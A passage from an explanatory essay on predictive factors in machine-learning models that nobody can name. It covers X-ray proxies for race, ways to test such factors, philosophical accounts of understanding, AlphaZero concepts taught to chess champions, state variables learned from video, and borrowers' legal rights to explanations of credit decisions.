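A network can use the direction of the X-ray beam as a clue about the patient. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, but often from front to back through very ill patients X-rayed in bed. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), which covers 112,104 X-rays, found that the odds of a recorded consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were more than three times as high with the front-to-back view. If one racial group has more X-rays taken in bed, a network can use the view as a proxy for race. Because hospitals everywhere follow similar practices, the proxy would still work at another hospital, so a test there would not expose it.

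Burns, Tignanelli, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a network could identify race just from how many pixels an X-ray has at each grey level, with no information about where those pixels are. Average brightness had been useless for this in Gichoya and colleagues' tests, so the signal must lie in how the grey levels are distributed. The distribution could reflect the patient's body, the machine's settings or both.

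Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RadDiff* that models distinguish racial groups by how the images were taken and not by anatomy. Their program compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. In tests on sets with a known difference, its top description scored 47% overall and 23% on the hardest sets. Because the program misses most subtle differences, its results can support an explanation based on image settings but can't rule out one based on anatomy.

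Image settings therefore explain part of the signal, and Lotter expects that many other factors contribute. It is still unclear why so little of an X-ray is enough, and how much of the accuracy would survive if hospitals took every image the same way.

### Tests that need no name

An analyst can learn a lot about a factor without knowing what it is. She can first test it at another site or with another instrument, as Obermeyer's team did with its ECG model and Goodfire did with DNA fragment length. This rules out a peculiarity of one site. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where each X-ray came from, which would not help at a new hospital. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart could still predict age and sex at another institution, but their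 predictions of race did not carry over well. The researchers think the race predictions relied on features already known to differ between the patient groups.

As the X-rays show, a factor that reflects practices shared by hospitals can still pass this test. Recording the same patients on two different machines would be more informative. If a patient's score changed with the machine, the factor would be at least partly an artefact of the equipment.

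Removing a candidate factor and measuring the drop in accuracy can show whether the model needs it. *An investigation into the causes of race bias in artificial intelligence–based cine cardiac magnetic resonance segmentation* (2025) did this with heart scans from the UK. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of predicting race almost to chance, so the clue was mostly outside the heart, although nobody had to identify it. A small drop is harder to interpret, because a model may rely heavily on a factor and still do well without it. For example, removing any one of nine parts of a chest X-ray had little effect, because the others contained similar information.

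An analyst can change the input itself in an experiment. The lender could slow the app down slightly for a random half of new applicants. If their sums shifted, the factor would partly measure the speed of the app. If they stayed the same, the analyst could rule out the slow server as the explanation.

However, changing a model's score doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Freiesleben mentions a credit model under which buying a bird could make someone eligible for a loan. People with more pets may well repay more often, but a new bird doesn't make anyone more reliable. To find out whether time on the terms screen itself affects repayment, the lender could keep a random half of applicants there for forty extra seconds, lend to both halves on the same terms and compare how many repay. If the repayment rates don't differ, the time was at most a proxy.

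Buckner regards this kind of control as strong evidence that a factor is real. Medicine might have stopped his migraine patterns, but it would have changed nothing in the forest. But he doesn't think every science can require such control, and he would sometimes accept a pattern that holds up in many different situations.

In a prospective trial, researchers fix the model and record its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. So they can't have adjusted the factor to fit results they had already seen, and the data can't have contained traces of the outcome, such as a note a doctor added after the diagnosis. They can also show the score to a random half of the doctors and compare how the patients fare. This tests whether using the factor helps patients, so a useful proxy can pass and even a real factor might fail.

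Using a factor to make decisions can also prevent new evidence about whether it works. A lender that rejects everyone with a high sum never learns whether they would have repaid, so the factor's record would look just as good if it had stopped predicting repayment. To keep testing the factor, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random and accept the losses.

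## What would count as understanding the factor

The lender could run all of these tests, find that its weighted sum predicts default year after year, and still employ nobody who can say what the sum measures. Whether anyone would then understand the sum depends on what understanding requires. People use the word for at least five achievements, and someone can manage one of them while failing at others:

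| Achievement | Test |
|---|---|
| Recognising the factor | Sort new cases by how strongly they show it, without seeing the model's scores |
| Predicting the model | Say how the model's output will differ in new or altered cases, without running the model |
| Changing the factor | Alter a case so that the factor moves by a chosen amount and little else does |
| Saying why it predicts the outcome | Propose a cause, work out something else that should follow from it, and check that |
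| Connecting it with other knowledge | Work out from other research where the factor should be strong, weak or misleading, and check that |

Chick sexers could recognise a male bead long before anyone described it. A researcher with a good generator can change a factor she can't recognise, because the generator makes the change for her. Goodfire's researchers could immediately connect DNA fragment length with cancer research, but they still don't know why fragment length predicts Alzheimer's.

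The tests have to specify which tools people may use. A doctor who needs a thermometer to detect a fever still recognises it, so it would be odd to fail the lender's analyst for using a computer to add up 340 terms. But the lender's model is little more than that sum, so computing it amounts to running the model. The analyst can therefore recognise the factor, but she can't predict the model's output without running it. A cardiologist who measures the slurred wave in a heart trace can get some idea of a large network's output from one simple calculation.

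### What philosophers ask for

The philosopher Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation. A physicist knows that heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure before she works out by how much. For a model, this standard is close to testing whether an analyst can predict its output. She would pass if she could watch a replay of someone filling in the form and correctly predict a high score.

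Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* builds on de Regt and treats understanding a model as using it successfully. Much then depends on which uses count. The lender already makes money using its sum, and few people would call that understanding. Success would at least have to include predicting what the model will do with an unusual applicant.

Páez also wants the field to stop using the word "explanation", because a scientific explanation has to be true and most methods only approximate the model. He argues against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that nothing is too complex to explain. On their view, a full list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output because the output follows from them. Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, since many sets of weights would predict equally well. His objection seems wrong for a model that people have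 full access to. Even if many sets of weights would fit the training data, the computer stores only one, and anyone with access can read it.

His better objection is that a list of weights describes one particular model, whereas a scientific law is supposed to be general. The lender's sum supports this objection, because the analyst can deduce every score from its weights, as Erasmus and colleagues require, and still doesn't understand the sum.

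Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in one's own words and drawing the right conclusions about similar cases. Suppose a colleague tells the analyst that a broker is behind the high sums. If the analyst can repeat this but can't say what should happen to the sums when the broker retires, she has learned a fact without understanding much. Because the abilities include giving an explanation, Hills's account requires language, but not a one-word name for the factor.

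Emily Sullivan and Florian Boge both ask what scientists can learn about the world from a model they can't follow. Sullivan argues that opacity is less of an obstacle than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model with its subject. Doctors could learn about a disease from a network whose calculations nobody understands if independent research supported the connection. Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network computes its output from not knowing what it has learned from the data. The second is more serious for a scientist who wants to explain something.

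The analyst knows exactly how her model works but has no idea what it has learned, so she is badly placed by Boge's standard, even though the model is simple. She is also badly placed by Sullivan's standard, but she could improve her position by slowing the app down as an experiment, which would give her some evidence about the link even if she still had no name for the factor. Such evidence is harder to collect without any idea of what the factor is, because one doesn't know which experiments to try.

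### Explanations after the fact

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for explaining a finished model even though the explanation is only approximate. Oh starts with human experts, who often decide well and then give reasons that don't match what they did. Studies by Bilalić and colleagues found that experts often attend to different things from the ones they report. Oh argues that if people accept expert judgement anyway, they can also accept after-the-fact explanations of models, as long as these reliably lead to knowledge.

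People trust a chick sexer because she correctly tells male chicks from female ones, though her account of how she does it may be wrong. Similarly, a model's good record seems to justify trusting its predictions, but not trusting an explanation of them.

Oh's stronger argument, however, is that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test on the world. The explanation only has to be true within stated limits. The slurred wave is an explanation of this kind. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than chance, which Bilodeau and colleagues found to be true of many popular ones. On this view, the evidence comes mainly from the later test, and an explanation that nobody can turn into a test is of little use.

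Unnamed factors are a problem for explanation algorithms, which need terms that mean something to the user. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman whose spam filter has flagged an email. She could ask why it flagged this one, how the filter works, or what distinguishes spam from normal email. They conclude that current algorithms can answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of interpreted attributes. An interpreted attribute is one whose meaning the user knows, such as the sender's domain.

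Renftle and colleagues divide this task into approximating the model and translating its attributes. The lender's difficulty is translation, because the sum is already exact. Even in a much shorter version of the sum, the attributes would still need translating.

### No understanding without a name?

If translation is impossible without a word to translate into, one might conclude that nobody can understand an unnamed factor at all:

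1. People can't understand a factor unless they have a concept of it.
2. They can't have a concept unless there is a public word for it.
3. There is no public word for an unnamed factor.
4. So nobody understands an unnamed factor.

The third premise is true when a model finds the factor, but it may not stay true. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that people took millennia to formalise basic quantities such as mass, momentum and acceleration. So the argument shows at most that nobody understands the factor yet.

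The history of such words also counts against the second premise. Whoever first introduces a word presumably has some idea of what it is for before the word becomes public. Even when people introduce a word as a placeholder, the word can't be what provides the understanding, because they can use it long before they understand what it refers to. Biologists, for example, spoke of genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

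A larger problem is that the argument seems convincing only if "concept" changes meaning between the premises. If having a concept means being able to sort cases by it, the first premise is plausible, but chick sexers and the customer with the green swatch are counterexamples to the second. If it means being able to communicate the concept in words, the second premise comes closer to the truth, although a long description would do as well as a single word. But then the first premise fails for recognising and changing a factor, since people can do both without describing it.

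It does have some force for the last two achievements. To say why a factor predicts something, or to connect it with other research, people have to make claims about it, so they need a way to refer to it. "Factor 7" or "whatever this sum measures" would be enough.

To test the second premise fairly, researchers would teach people a concept that has never had a name and measure whether they can use it. The pathologists who learned to recognise a tumour feature were not a fair test, because the feature already had a descriptive name. A study of the chess program AlphaZero comes closer.

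### How AlphaZero's concepts reached four world champions

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows many possible continuations and picks the best. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts behind whole plans. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's internal representation. Their method works roughly like this:

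1. Choose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. These positions probably require something that the program learned late.
2. Take the line of play that the search preferred and several worse lines that it explored.
3. Record the network's internal representation after each move of every line.
4. Find a direction along which the preferred line scores higher than the worse ones throughout, or lower if the plan works by preventing something. Favour directions with few nonzero weights, which leave out irrelevant information.
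5. Search for other positions in which the same direction separates good lines from bad. These serve as examples of the concept.

The researchers searched two layers of AlphaZero's network in which positions from its own games spanned more independent directions than positions from human games. In one layer, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

Many candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a few examples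 raised them to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. This first filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. Of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters. This filter judges novelty only by the games played, so a grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea well but rarely get a chance to play it.

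Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They solved these puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never showed them a label for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
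|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moves it further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king exposed. White can later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

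In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept roughly as exploiting weaknesses for long-term goals, but warn that this may not capture the whole idea. The grandmaster who studied the concept still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

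The researchers also began to connect the new concept with existing chess knowledge. McGrath and colleagues had already found human concepts in the program's network, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, so the researchers could calculate which known concepts the new one tends to occur with. They found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Another set of elite players could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts, then solved the same final puzzles. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the champions may have only learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. The test with student networks included such a comparison, so the evidence that the concepts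 can be taught is stronger for machines than for people.

The sample is also tiny, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Each champion studied different concepts, so every concept was tried on only one person. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the thirteen changes are all whole numbers, and three are zero and two negative. With that average, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

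If the gain does come from the concepts, it counts against the second premise, because the champions learned to apply an idea that nobody had named. They didn't learn it without language, since they had many words for its ingredients, such as "weakness" and "sacrifice". They partly reached two of the five achievements, recognising the concepts and predicting the model, but still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

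### What a label adds

People can also name a factor without understanding it. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it makes people sleep. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo published three experiments in 2017 on whether people accept explanations like this.

In the first two experiments, participants judged explanations that attributed someone's behaviour to a tendency or condition. They found explanations that named the tendency or condition more satisfying than otherwise equivalent ones that didn't. The third experiment suggested that this is because, when a category has a name, people infer that something underlies it and causes the behaviour.

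This is often a sensible inference. Doctors don't usually name a syndrome unless they have seen the same symptoms together many times, so a name can be evidence that there is something to find. A name that someone has just invented for a model's factor provides no such evidence. If the analyst called her sum "screen drift", her colleagues might start to say that some applicants default because of their screen drift. They would probably imagine a trait of those applicants, and might stop looking for other explanations, even if the sum reflected only a slow server.

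### Variables for a flame

In a harder case, from physics, a network finds quantities that predict well but that people have trouble interpreting. Physicists describe a moving system with state variables, a minimal set of numbers that determines what it will do next. A swinging pendulum needs two, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A single small colour video frame of the pendulum contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving.

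Chen and colleagues wanted to find state variables from video alone. They used recordings of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp, a flame and an "air dancer", the kind of fabric figure that flaps about above a fan. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, passing everything through an internal list of 64 or 8,192 numbers.
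2. Estimate how many independent variables those lists really contain.
3. Train a second network to compress each list to that many numbers and reconstruct the list from them. The compressed numbers are the candidate state variables.

The estimate in the second step comes from counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance from one of them gives about twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it gives four times as many, and with *d* independent variables it gives 2^*d* times as many, so sixteen times as many neighbours would mean four variables.

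A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four state variables: two angles and two speeds. According to Columbia Engineering, the program's answer was 4.7, which corresponds to about 26 times as many neighbours when the distance doubles. Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This gave the correct four, whereas ordinary rounding would have given five. The method was meant to need no knowledge of mechanics, but a little helped here. A later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), looks for variables that change smoothly over time and rounds to the nearest whole number.

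The researchers tested long-range prediction by feeding each prediction back in to make the next one. Networks with long internal lists soon produced blurred pictures or an empty background for the more complicated pendulums. Predictions that passed through the few compressed state variables stayed stable, even when a coloured square covered part of the original picture. But each step through these variables was less accurate, so the best results came from taking several steps with the long list and then one with the compressed variables.

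The meaning of the variables was mostly unclear. Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, said in a release that Slashdot reposted that the program found the same number of variables each time it restarted, but the variables themselves were different.

More than one set of variables can describe the same motion. Suppose a pendulum has an angle of 10 and a speed of 4, in suitable units. A program could instead store their sum, 14, and their difference, 6. Neither number has an everyday name, but together they contain the same information, since (14 + 6)/2 is the angle and (14 − 6)/2 is the speed. The program's variables might be much more complicated mixtures of this kind.

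Chen and colleagues tested this by training another small network to calculate familiar quantities from the new variables. For the single pendulum, it got the angle to within about 6 degrees, compared with 20 or more when it used the same number of variables from a standard linear method. For the double pendulum, the error was about 10 degrees for each arm, compared with 17 for the better linear version. The new variables therefore contain the familiar quantities, at least roughly. But the translation is itself a neural network, and training it requires a physicist who already knows which quantities it should calculate. Nobody has a list of those quantities for a flame, and Chen and colleagues leave interpreting variables like these to future research.

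The researchers achieved recognition, if the networks count as a measuring instrument, because the networks can compute the variables for new videos of the same system. The researchers didn't learn to predict the model, since nobody can watch a flame and say what one of its variables will do next. They also didn't test whether anyone could change a variable deliberately, because their experiments altered the pictures, not the variables. It would be worth raising a single variable, having the networks draw the resulting flame and looking at what changed, as with a morphed face.

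The only explanation for why the variables predict is a general one, that any complete set of state variables determines what happens next. This doesn't identify the physical process that any one variable tracks. The pendulum variables connect only partly with other knowledge, and the flame variables don't connect with it at all.

Inventing names for the flame's variables would achieve little, because the next run would produce different variables. The number of variables is more informative because it stays the same between runs, and physicists know what it means even when they can't interpret any of the variables.

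## What people affected by a decision can be told

When a lender refuses someone a loan because of an unnamed factor, the borrower may want to know why and may have a legal right to an answer, whereas a physicist who predicts a flame from variables that nobody can interpret doesn't owe anyone an explanation.

Suppose the lender's app automatically refuses anyone whose weighted sum is above a cut-off, and one applicant's sum is 0.05 too high. She might want an explanation so that she can correct an error, contest the decision, get a loan next time or judge whether the lender's grounds were fair. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people assess whether a decision was justified. A factor's lack of a human name matters most for that purpose.

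### What she can do without a name

To find an error, she needs the values the app logged for her. If they show that she spent 12 seconds longer than average on the terms screen, she may remember her phone ringing then. At 0.021 per second, the call added 0.252 to her sum, so without it she would have got the loan. She can point this out without knowing what the sum measures. But most of the list is hard for her to check, because hardly anyone knows how long they paused before typing an amount. A wrong income would be easier to correct, because she could show a payslip.

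If the lender had refused the applicant for haste, she could have replied that she had been careful and that the timings were misleading. She can't make that objection when the refusal is based on a sum calculated from the timings, because nobody claims that the sum measures anything beyond them.

A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant what to change next time. Three seconds less on the terms screen would have been enough, and so would four more corrections to her address, at 0.013 each. Both statements are true but poor advice. When she fills in the form again, the other 339 quantities will change a little too, and the lender may have retrained the model by then. Even if either change works, it won't make her more likely to repay, and the sum may stop predicting default once many applicants know about it. Paying off an overdue bill, by contrast, would probably help her with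 any lender.

To contest the refusal, she has to argue that the lender's rule shouldn't count against her. If she is blind and uses software that reads each screen aloud, the list of inputs may be all she needs, because she can object that the lender is treating the effects of her disability as a sign of risk. Other exceptions are harder to argue as long as nobody knows why high sums go with default, because neither she nor the lender can tell which facts about her are relevant. If the lender knew that high sums came from forms that brokers filled in, she could show that she filled in her own.

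### Rules that make no intuitive sense

Whether a ground for refusing a loan is fair depends partly on why it predicts default, and neither a list of inputs nor a counterfactual shows that. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and complex for people to inspect and follow. It is non-intuitive if people can state the rules but can't see why they should predict the outcome. Disclosing the rules in a form people can follow solves only the first problem. To solve the second, people need to know why the rules are what they are.

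The lender's model has both problems, since few people could take in its 340 terms. If the analyst found a five-term formula that ranked applicants equally well, the borrower could check her own score with a calculator, and the model would no longer be inscrutable. But she still couldn't see what those five numbers, weighted that way, have to do with repaying a loan.

A factor with a name can also be non-intuitive. Berg and colleagues, for example, predicted non-payment partly from typing errors in customers' email addresses. People know what a typing error is but can disagree about why it predicts non-payment. They might suspect carelessness, a false address or poor eyesight, and many would think it unfair to refuse someone credit for poor eyesight. They can debate these explanations because the factor has a name, even though the name doesn't settle which is right.

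According to Selbst and Barocas, when people are told what a rule is, they usually judge whether it is fair by intuition, without noticing that they are doing so. Nobody has to tell a borrower why missed payments matter. But lenders value machine learning partly because it finds relationships that defy intuition, and people can't use intuition to judge whether a rule based on those relationships is fair. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to explain how they built the model as well as what it does.

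An algorithm set the unnamed factor's weights, but people decided to log the timings, chose the old loans to train on, defined default and picked the tests the model had to pass. The lender can give reasons for each of these decisions, and the borrower can judge them without a name for the factor. She might object, for instance, that a lender shouldn't record how long people hesitate. However, a careful process doesn't show that the factor is a fair reason to refuse her a loan.

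### Groups that nobody recognises

People often judge a rule by asking whom it puts at a disadvantage. Anti-discrimination law protects listed characteristics such as sex, race and religion. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that this list misses many of the groups that models create, which she calls algorithmic groups. Some are familiar, such as dog owners or video gamers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes* notes that a system can also group people by how they click and scroll, and that such groups can affect decisions about loans. The applicants with high sums are a group of this kind. They don't know they belong to it, and nobody can say what they have in common.

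Wachter argues that current law protects an algorithmic group only if someone can map it onto a listed group, which is rarely possible in practice. The lender can check for such a link without naming the factor. Suppose its model refuses 36% of women and 24% of men, but 27% of women and 25% of men when the analyst leaves out the sum. The sum then accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points of difference, and women could argue that it indirectly discriminates against them. If leaving out the sum made no difference to any listed group, applicants with high sums would have no such argument, however arbitrary the sum might be.

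Algorithmic groups are hard to protect partly because legal protection is often based on immutable characteristics, meaning ones that people can't change. Brand (2022) explains in *AI and anti-discrimination law* that owning a dog or playing video games doesn't fit that definition. Wachter replies that algorithmic groups can be immutable in practice. The borrower could have left the terms screen three seconds earlier, but she couldn't have known that it mattered. Wachter says that members of a group have so little control partly because there is no social concept for the group.

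Even so, there are good reasons to hesitate before protecting such groups. Every rule for choosing among applicants creates a group of people who lose out, so a law that protected all of them would prevent lenders from refusing anyone. Protecting only people who were refused for something they couldn't control would still be too broad, because borrowers also have little control over some grounds for refusal that most people accept, such as losing their income when a factory closes.

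Anti-discrimination law also responds to a history in which the same people were shut out of jobs, housing and credit. Applicants with high sums have no shared history, and the group may disappear when the lender retrains its model. This objection would be weaker if many lenders bought the same model, because the same people could then be refused by all of them. For a single lender, requiring good reasons for the criterion seems more promising than adding the people it disadvantages to a list of protected groups.

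### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't simply tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. It also requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons even when their connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to her, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the duty addresses models that are inscrutable but does little about those that are non-intuitive.

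Suppose the borrower's sum is 6.0 above the average, and the four largest contributions to that difference are 0.25, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.10. The lender could choose among several notices:

| Reason in the notice | Problem |
|---|---|
| The four inputs that contributed most | They account for 0.60 of the 6.0, or 10% |
| All 340 inputs | Nobody would call 340 reasons the principal ones |
| "How you filled in the form" | It covers everything but isn't specific |
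| "You applied in a hurry" | It is specific but false, since the sum doesn't measure haste |

The last notice substitutes the nearest familiar concept for the factor, and it is probably the one that the borrower would find most satisfying.

It is unclear under Regulation B whether this lender scored 340 factors or one. If it scored 340, a notice listing four inputs may well be legal, although the borrower learns very little from it. If it scored one, the lender has to describe that factor but can't.

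The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once took a stricter position. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. A second circular, 2023-03, told lenders to pick a reason from the regulation's sample form only if it was the real one, and to give enough detail when they based a decision on people's behaviour. Together, the circulars would probably have ruled out the last two notices in the table, and might have ruled out the lender's whole model if the CFPB had treated the sum as the real reason.

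The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Its notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A judge could therefore still agree with the circulars, but lenders no longer have the agency's stated interpretation of the rule.

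### The European right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was in fact good. She asked how the company had assessed her so that she could understand the calculation and, if necessary, correct it.

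The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself. But the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

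So the lender can't comply just by printing its 340 terms. Telling the borrower about the three seconds on the terms screen would be concise and easy to follow. But the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the requirement more strongly. It says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which the three seconds alone would hardly do.

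The lender can explain that it adds up weighted timings and give a few examples. That is enough if a principle can be a rule of arithmetic, but not if it has to be a reason that the borrower could accept or dispute, because the lender has no such reason to give. The Dun & Bradstreet case was about information that a company had withheld, so the court didn't have to decide what happens when a company has nothing more to reveal.

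The court's procedure for trade secrets doesn't help here either, because a judge who saw the lender's formula would know no more than the analyst does. Under that procedure, a company that wants to protect its formula has to inform an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

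Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to an explanation that is separate from the GDPR right. It applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list.

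The date from which borrowers can use this right is less clear. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of it but doesn't mention Article 86, so the right formally applies already. But the same regulation postponed the rules that classify listed systems, including credit scoring, as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender can argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover, while a borrower can answer that credit scoring is already on the Act's list. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender that keeps its existing model might avoid the duty for longer.

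For an unnamed factor, the words "main elements" matter more than the date. The lender can easily explain the system's role, which was to refuse the loan. The main element of the decision was the sum, and Article 86 doesn't specify whether the lender must only identify it or also describe what it represents. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, identifying the sum alone would probably not be enough.

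### Barring unnamed factors or auditing them

Lawmakers could bar unnamed factors from decisions that seriously affect people. Someone refused a loan would then get reasons they could check, dispute and perhaps act on, but predictions would be less accurate wherever an unnamed factor would have improved them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that lawmakers should address this trade-off openly. They consider after-the-fact explanations of opaque models of little use for transparency, but accept that switching to an interpretable model sometimes reduces accuracy.

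Other borrowers would bear part of that cost. Suppose the lender can fund 600 loans for 1,000 applicants. If 48 borrowers default when it uses the sum and 60 when it uses only named factors, barring the sum causes 12 more defaults, and the lender may recover the losses through higher interest rates. The lender will also refuse some applicants it would have approved using the sum. It can give them a reason they understand, but that reason will come from a model that is more often wrong.

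A ban would also be hard to write. All 340 inputs have names, so a ban on unnamed inputs wouldn't affect the lender. A limit on the number of terms would cover the lender's model, but also a hospital model that adds up 200 well-known risks. A better rule would require a written description that newcomers can use to sort applicants, because otherwise the lender could invent a label for its sum.

The alternative is to allow unnamed factors once they have passed an audit. The lender would have to put its sum through the tests that work without a name, including approving some people with high sums at random. Auditors would also compare refusal rates across protected groups. The 2026 amendments make this easier in the EU by letting companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation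 Timeline* points out that companies that aren't providers of high-risk systems may look for bias this way but don't have to.

Audits cost money, and random approvals cost more. Audits also miss groups that nobody has recorded, which are the groups Wachter is concerned about. And they don't help the borrower much. She learns that an independent auditor found the sum accurate and unbiased on average, but it may still be wrong about her. If 30% of people with high sums would default, the other 70% would repay if they were given loans. Named factors lead to such mistakes too, but a borrower who missed a payment while she was in hospital can explain why it was an exception. She can't do this with an unnamed factor, because she doesn't know what would count as an exception.

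An appeal could make up for some of this. The borrower could submit her bank statements and have a member of staff decide the case from named factors alone. The staff member should not see the sum, because it might influence the decision. Appeals would take staff time and lose the sum's extra accuracy, but they would let people contest a refusal that nobody can explain to them.

The lender could also use the sum only to approve people it would have refused on the named factors alone. Everyone it still refused would have failed on named factors and could learn which ones. But a refused applicant's notice would leave out that a lower sum would have got her approved. And if the lender has money for only 600 loans, each person it approves because of the sum takes a loan that would otherwise have gone to someone else.
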